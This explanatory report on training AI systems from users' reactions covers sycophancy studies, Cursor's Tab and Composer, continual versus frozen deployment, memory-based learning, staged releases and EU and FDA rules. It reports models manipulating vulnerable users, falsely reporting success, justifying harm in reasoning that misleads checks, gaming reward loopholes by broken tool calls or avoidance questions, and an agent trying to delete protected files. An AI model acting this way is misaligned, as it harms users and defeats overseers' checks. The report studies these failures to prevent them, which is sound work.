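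A model can sometimes raise its average reward by encouraging only the users who seem vulnerable, even when the encouragement is harmful. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 users are vulnerable, and encouragement gets a reward of 1 from them and −1 from anyone else, while honest advice gets the reverse. A model that treated everyone alike would do best to be honest. But if all 200 vulnerable users and 98 of the others use some phrase in their messages, about 67 per cent of the people who use it are vulnerable. Encouraging all of them then raises the average reward, though the 98 others get the harmful advice too. If 490 of the others used the phrase, only 29 per cent of this group would be vulnerable, and honest advice would get the higher reward.

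The cue that identifies vulnerable users can be arbitrary. In one version, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described the users' gullibility. In another, the opening messages contained no clue, so the model had to work out during the conversation who was vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

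Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because when it reasoned before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix safety data into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

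The second was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and filter out harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned from borderline ones. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

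These experiments do not show how often real chatbots behave this way, because the booking tool always failed and risky actions unrealistically led to good experiences. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. How much the results matter in practice depends mainly on whether some real users reward responses that harm them.

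### What real users reward

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Compared with the other group, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9 per cent higher and trusted it more. The study measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not what they did.

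Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they already regretted it.

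The study can't show how the same people would have rated a different response. It found that a reward model can be less biased than raw ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the share of potentially disempowering responses did not change substantially. This fits OpenAI's view that a broader reward signal had been limiting sycophancy.

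Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. In the simplest case, the reward for agreeing with a user's mistake exceeds the reward for correcting it by a fixed amount, Δ. If β is the strength of optimisation, then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βΔ)

If a model agrees with a mistake 20 per cent of the time and Δ is 1, a β of 1 raises the rate to 40 per cent and a β of 2 to 65 per cent. A model that starts at 1 per cent reaches only 2.7 and 6.9 per cent at the same values of β, so a model that rarely agrees with mistakes is much harder to corrupt. If Δ is negative, the same optimisation makes the model less sycophantic.

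The researchers tested public reward models on prompts in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. On 30 to 40 per cent of these prompts, agreeing with the user received a higher average score than correcting them. Selecting high-scoring responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up ratings.

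Sycophancy also has sources other than user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These mixed results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the reward. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the study didn't test training on a live product's ratings, so it doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. But it suggests that a company could stop using ratings and still have a sycophantic model.

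Training a model to sound friendly may be enough to make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised error rates by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the prompt included a user's belief. At Meta, the most visible effect of training on users' heart reactions was a more cheerful tone.

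### Cursor's Tab model

Programmers using Cursor's Tab model react to specific code suggestions rather than to something as broad as a chatbot's tone. The model predicts a programmer's next change to the code, and the programmer can press a key to accept it. It handles over 400 million requests a day.

Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the system also has to decide when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used a separate model to score each situation and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make this decision. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

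0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The Tab model gets the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. This merges prediction with the decision, but Tab isn't fully a joined system because its reward doesn't count what the model might learn from a suggestion.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the amount of coding stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer that they didn't want.

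### Composer's two loopholes

Composer is Cursor's agent for editing code and running commands. Daily Dose of DS's *RL Course Part 13* dates Cursor's account of its training to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

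Jackson and colleagues report two reward hacks, both caused by rules about what counted in training. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a type of task 20 per cent of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes valid attempts less likely. It doesn't directly make broken calls less likely, because Cursor has removed them from the data. Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, broken calls become more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If each one earns −1, a valid attempt has the higher average reward.

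The second hack was to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question and writing no code. In the same example, a question would earn 0 and an attempt −0.6. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

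Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, but a programmer using Tab can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for work and is waiting for it, so the user is worse off when Composer avoids the task, and the reward did not account for this.

The judge in Williams and colleagues' experiments created a similar loophole by discarding harmful conversations, which removed the reward for them but added no penalty. One version instead counted them as negative examples, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. This did not fully solve the problem because the judge missed subtle manipulation, whereas software can reliably detect an invalid tool call.

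### When users' reactions expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". If the reward truly captures what users want, they add, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but it is hard to establish whether it does.

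The argument is most convincing when users can see a failure and dislike it. Programmers often find out quickly whether code runs. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Daily Dose of DS gives both reactions as examples of what Cursor rewards. The test shows that training improved the rewarded reactions, but not that the code was better in ways users couldn't see, since an edit with a security flaw can stay in a program for months.

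| Case | Can the user see the problem when reacting? | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | Yes | Unfavourable |
| A failed booking that the chatbot reports as a success | No | Favourable |
| Flattering advice about a conflict | Rarely | Favourable |
| A message the user already regrets sending | Yes | Unfavourable |

Even when users can see a failure, someone has to make sure that training counts it properly. Broken tool calls and pointless questions gave Cursor's users good reason to be annoyed, but both became more common until its engineers changed how training counted them. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, describes a process in which people play a larger part. Its engineers realised that their agent lacked efficient tools for finding definitions in code, built those tools and then retrained it.

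Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer between reactions. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result. It would also be harder to tell which step deserved the credit. Cursor notes in *Composer 2.5* that a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Asking users for ratings later would catch some of the harm that immediate reactions miss, such as a booking that turns out not to exist or a message that damages a friendship. It would help less with users who have come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, so even their later ratings would probably be favourable.

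## Freezing or updating a deployed system

Most organisations train a model, freeze its weights and use it until they replace it, although Cursor updates its coding models within hours. Freezing separates learning from decision-making in time, whereas in continual learning a system keeps learning after deployment. Freezing also gives people a chance to check each change before it takes effect. But a system with frozen weights can still adapt to feedback and influence the data that its successor will learn from.

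### What a frozen model makes possible

When developers test a frozen model, they test the same model that people will use. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. About 3,000 test cases without a failure are enough, if they resemble real use. If the model changed every two hours, the developer would need about 36,000 test cases a day for the same assurance, because a test of one version proves little about the next.

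Freezing a system also gives regulators a fixed version to certify. Investigators can rerun the model that made a disputed decision, and the developer can go back to an old version if its replacement fails.

*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) warns that continual learning could make a safe model unsafe. Malicious users might feed it poisoned data, or it might lose its safety training by accident. But the paper also shows that tests of a frozen model can miss abilities it gains after release. Even though its weights stay the same, it can do more when someone gives it better tools or more computing time for each answer. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown security flaw.

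### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that many systems should never stop learning. They give four reasons why a deployed system's world keeps changing:

- The system's own actions change it. A ride-hailing service that sends a driver across town changes which drivers are near the next passenger.
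- Outside conditions change, as when hardware wears out or demand shifts with the seasons.
- People change what they want from the system, for example because of a new regulation.
- The system meets situations that its training did not cover.

Defenders of freezing say that a fixed policy is safer because developers can catalogue its failures in advance. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either becomes less safe as the world changes or depends on people to intervene, which has its own risks. They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

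The researchers illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing upright and balance. The joint gradually rusts, so the agent needs more and more force. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learning agent. On the rusting one, the copies got worse because they had not learned to push hard enough, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. More frequent copies would probably have narrowed the gap.

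Their main commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with passengers using a system that learned from each result. Lyft's researchers reported that passengers waited less and that drivers completed millions more rides a year, which brought in over $30 million in extra annual revenue. They admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company tested the system extensively before using it everywhere.

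Both examples have an unusually good reward signal. The simulation calculates the pendulum's reward from its true position and speed, and Lyft knows whether a ride took place. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy reward signal, but they list clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback that companies neglect. The experiments with chatbots trained on users' reactions showed that such feedback can reward harmful behavior even when it is plentiful. The argument for continual learning is therefore much stronger for Lyft than for a chatbot that gives personal advice.

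### How often to update

Most organisations freeze a model but replace it from time to time. The best interval between replacements depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated and on the expected cost of faults from each update. Suppose a delivery company's model becomes outdated at a steady rate, costing the company 100 a week after one week, 200 a week after two, and so on. Each update has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that costs 40,000 before the company can reverse it, so the expected cost is 800 per update.

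| Weeks between updates | Average weekly loss from an outdated model | Expected weekly loss from faulty updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 16 | 800 | 50 | 850 |

If d is the weekly growth in the loss and F is the expected cost of faults per update, the best interval is

√(2F/d)

The best interval here is four weeks. If better checks reduced F to 200, it would be two weeks, and the total loss would fall from 400 to 200. Careful checking therefore makes frequent updates worthwhile, though it is often seen as a reason to update slowly.

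The formula assumes that each update's faults are independent of the previous update's. This assumption fails in a feedback loop, because a faulty version collects the data used to train its successor.

A company can also limit the damage from an outdated model by changing the decision rule. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules that benefit from good predictions but limit the losses from bad ones. Suppose a company can rent a machine for 1 a day or buy it for 100, and an old model predicts that it will need the machine for more than 100 days. If the company buys at once and needs the machine for only one day, it pays 100 times as much as necessary. If it rents for 49 days and then buys, it never pays more than about three times as much as necessary, however wrong the prediction is. When the prediction is right, the company pays about 50 per cent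 more than if it had bought at once. Zhao and colleagues note that such guarantees usually don't account for feedback and retraining.

### Reward hacking without any training

A language model with frozen weights can still adapt during a task, because earlier results become part of its input. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues gave the name in-context reward hacking to what happens when a model improves its score in this way and causes harm as a side effect. It can happen by two routes:

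- In output refinement, the model rewrites its output to get a better reaction. GPT-4 made posts on Twitter more toxic when its task was to increase engagement.
- In policy refinement, the model changes its plan when it meets an obstacle. An agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files so that it could complete more of its task.

Small steps can add up quickly. Suppose a model writes two versions of a post each day, one slightly angrier than the previous day's and one slightly calmer, and each step towards anger brings 5 per cent more replies. If the model always continues from the more popular version, after ten days the post is ten steps angrier and gets 63 per cent more replies, even though nobody asked for anger and the model's weights have not changed.

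*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes on four models. In the output-refinement test, the models repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. In the policy-refinement test, they used simulated tools in tasks where mistakes could leak private data or lose money.

| Model | Runs in which tweets became more toxic | Rate of unsafe behaviour in tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
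| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity had only varied at random, it would have risen in about half the runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence by itself. The figures for the other three models are well above half. All four models are now old, but *COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models it tested did considerable in-context reward hacking when they revised programs in response to incorrect test results.

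Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require retraining. The model first lists safety rules that the user probably intended but left out, such as not deleting protected files. It then generates several possible actions, combines and varies them, and stops if all of them break the rules. With GPT-4, this reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76 to 37 per cent and the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22 to 7 per cent. However, GPT-4o selected the actions in the tool tasks and GPT-4 judged them, so both models may have missed the same problems.

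A model can also learn to get high scores from a judge without pleasing the people the judge stands in for. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times. A second copy of GPT-3.5 acted as the judge, scoring each version and suggesting improvements using the same marking guide as human readers. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round.

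A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to those of human readers. The gap between the judge's scores and the readers' was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Shared history therefore seems to have been an important cause of the gap, and a developer could use a judge that hasn't seen that history. The problem was weaker with GPT-4.

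### Learning through stored memory

Many agents also keep notes that outlast a single conversation and can be used in later tasks. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much a frozen model can learn from such notes. Their agents answered simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent could write a short rule stating what to do in a given situation, and search these rules in later conversations. Each agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times.

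| Model | Feedback after each conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | Whether it succeeded | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large | Whether it succeeded and, after a failure, the correct actions | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Whether it succeeded and, after a failure, the correct actions | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, when its memory was empty, and 23 on the fourth. The memories also helped other models. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, more often than with its own.

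The feedback in this experiment was always correct, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The tasks were also repeats, so the results show that agents can remember how to handle familiar situations but not that they can handle new ones.

Stored memory has some safety advantages over new weights, because people can read the rules and delete a bad one. Tablan and colleagues also kept learning separate from acting. Their agent could save a rule only after a conversation had ended and the feedback had arrived, which prevented it from storing a mistake it was confident about mid-conversation. But a bad rule can spread to other models as easily as a good one, and an agent's behaviour can change every day while its model keeps the same version number. A developer who tests only the model will miss these changes, so the tests and backups need to include the memory.

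### Small models that trained every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when errors in feedback accumulate over many updates. Small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, attempted tasks during simulated days. Each night, a judge selected the attempts worth learning from, and the system trained a small set of added weights on them. Most of the 127 runs used a simulated online shop, with scores from 0 to 100.

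| Who chose the lessons | Average score after 14 days | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | – |
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself | 27 | – |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate frozen model that read the user's reaction | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

The year-long results come from separate runs, and the frozen judge in the last row dealt with more realistic users. Models that judged themselves improved to about 50 after a week, then lost most of what they had learned.

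An earlier version of the frozen judge sometimes scored politeness as approval. When the model failed to buy a pair of shoes and the user thanked it warmly for trying, the judge gave the reaction the top score, and the model trained on the failure. Three of five models collapsed after one night, having learned from one to three such attempts. The version in the table first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and failures as successes, compared with 15.8 per cent for the earlier version. Its models still declined after two weeks, although at least 90 per cent of their lessons were correct in the four runs that didn't collapse. Kongsilp could not establish why they declined. These models had only about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as the models trained on true outcomes.

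Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, so they sincerely thanked it after many failures. Of the lessons selected from their reactions, 80 per cent were failed attempts. The larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days.

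Even training only on true successes reduced the larger model's success rate, from 23 to 13 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the successes used for training came from airline tasks, and the model got better at those tasks but worse at the other two kinds. This weakens the case for continual learning, because it suggests that a system needs both a trustworthy reward and a balanced set of training examples.

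The results come from very small models and simulated users, with only three runs for each condition in the customer-service test. In the shop, nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. A larger model might judge its own performance more accurately, and because it would start with more skills, its performance might not collapse after a few bad lessons.

### A procedure for releasing updates

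An organisation can collect data continuously but release new versions in stages, which lets it learn from use and still check each change. The table describes one such procedure, which combines measures that Behdin and colleagues recommend with others from earlier cases.

| Step | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log each input, action, model version and later outcome | Training data that an earlier version influenced | Outcomes that nobody observes, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
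| 2. Keep a randomly chosen group on the old version | Harm from the update that looks like a change in the world | Effects that spread from one group to the other |
| 3. Test the new version before release | Lost skills and known faults | Faults for which nobody has written a test |
| 4. Release it to a small share of users, then to more | Common faults, before they reach everyone | Rare or slow harm |
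| 5. Monitor outcomes | Gradual decline | Harm that improves the chosen measure, such as flattery that raises ratings |
| 6. Return to the old version if necessary | Continued harm from the new version | Harm already done, and bad data already collected |

Logs should record the model version, any stored memories the system used, and the probability of each action. Analysts need the model version to tell which outcomes a faulty model influenced, and the probabilities to reweight the data.

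If results get worse in both the comparison group and the group using the new version, the world has probably changed, but if they get worse only with the new version, the update probably caused the decline. Detecting small differences requires large groups. An organisation needs about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of noticing a fall in the success rate from 90 to 89 per cent.

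Comparing random groups doesn't work well when one group's treatment affects the other. If Lyft used a new matching method for half its passengers, the new method would take drivers away from the other half. Lyft instead used switchback experiments, which alternate between two methods over time. But when the old method takes over, drivers are still where the new one left them, which skews the comparison. Analysts can leave out the period just after each switch, but short periods can't reveal effects that take months, such as drivers leaving the company.

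Before release, developers should rerun tests for every fault they have found. Behdin and colleagues also suggest changing the rewards or distorting the inputs to see how the system adapts. This is especially useful for a system that keeps learning, since a test of its current behaviour doesn't show how it will respond to misleading feedback.

A gradual release limits the number of people at risk. Suppose an update would seriously harm 1 in 10,000 of a product's million users. Releasing it to 1 per cent of them would harm one person on average instead of 100. But there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody in this first group would be harmed, so finding no harm there doesn't prove that the update is safe.

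Monitoring needs at least one measure that the system isn't trained to improve. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that users' approval is not enough when the model has also been trained on it. Ratings that users give later could be such a measure, if they aren't used in training. The organisation should decide in advance what result would stop the release, because a team that has just finished an update has reasons to explain away a bad result.

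Going back to the old version does not repair the data. In Kongsilp's 60-day experiment, one model learned from a single failed attempt on its first night and scored 0 for the rest of the run, while it kept training on its own bad lessons. After a rollback, the organisation should remove or correct the data the faulty version produced and any memories based on that data. Otherwise the next update may bring the fault back.

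### Reward Reports

An update is easier to check if someone has written down what the system is supposed to optimise. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. It states which kinds of feedback the system takes into account, which performance measures the designers considered, why they chose the system's possible actions, observations and rewards, and when they will review these choices. The designers update the report as they learn how the system behaves in use.

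The proposal builds on model cards and datasheets, which describe a trained model and a dataset. Those documents suit a model whose main risk lies in its outputs. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the risk in reinforcement learning starts earlier, with the definition of the task. They want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use the reports, and courts to be able to examine the choices in them.

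If a report on Cursor's Composer had listed the responses that training did not penalise, a reviewer might have noticed its two loopholes. But the designers hadn't foreseen them, and a report can't list effects that nobody has thought of. Such a report may be most useful after a failure, when investigators can compare what the designers expected with what happened.

### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible", and must address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a loan, a job or a place in education.

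This duty does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that, according to Cooley, a law firm, came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 15:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education
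- 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has mainly bought itself time.

Article 15(4) does not define "continues to learn", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a system whose weights are frozen but whose memory grows, or one that the developer retrains every month and releases as a new version. It also doesn't define a biased output or specify how much reduction is enough. It refers only to bias, so it might not cover a feedback loop that makes a system's advice worse for everyone. General-purpose chatbots are mostly outside the high-risk category, so the article would probably not have applied to OpenAI's sycophantic update.

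Article 43(4) of the Act makes planned learning easier. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new compliance assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the developer described it in advance and included it in the first assessment.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it completed in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

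- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

The guidance is not binding, but the manufacturer has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

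Of the two, only the EU rule mentions feedback loops, and it prescribes no procedure for dealing with them. Under the American law's procedure, manufacturers propose their own standards for an acceptable update. Suppose a plan allowed any update to a hospital's survival model that did not lower its AUC. That plan would have allowed the retrained model in the earlier example, which kept patients from a treatment they needed. To catch this harm, the plan would also have to require a comparison of patients' outcomes with and without the model.
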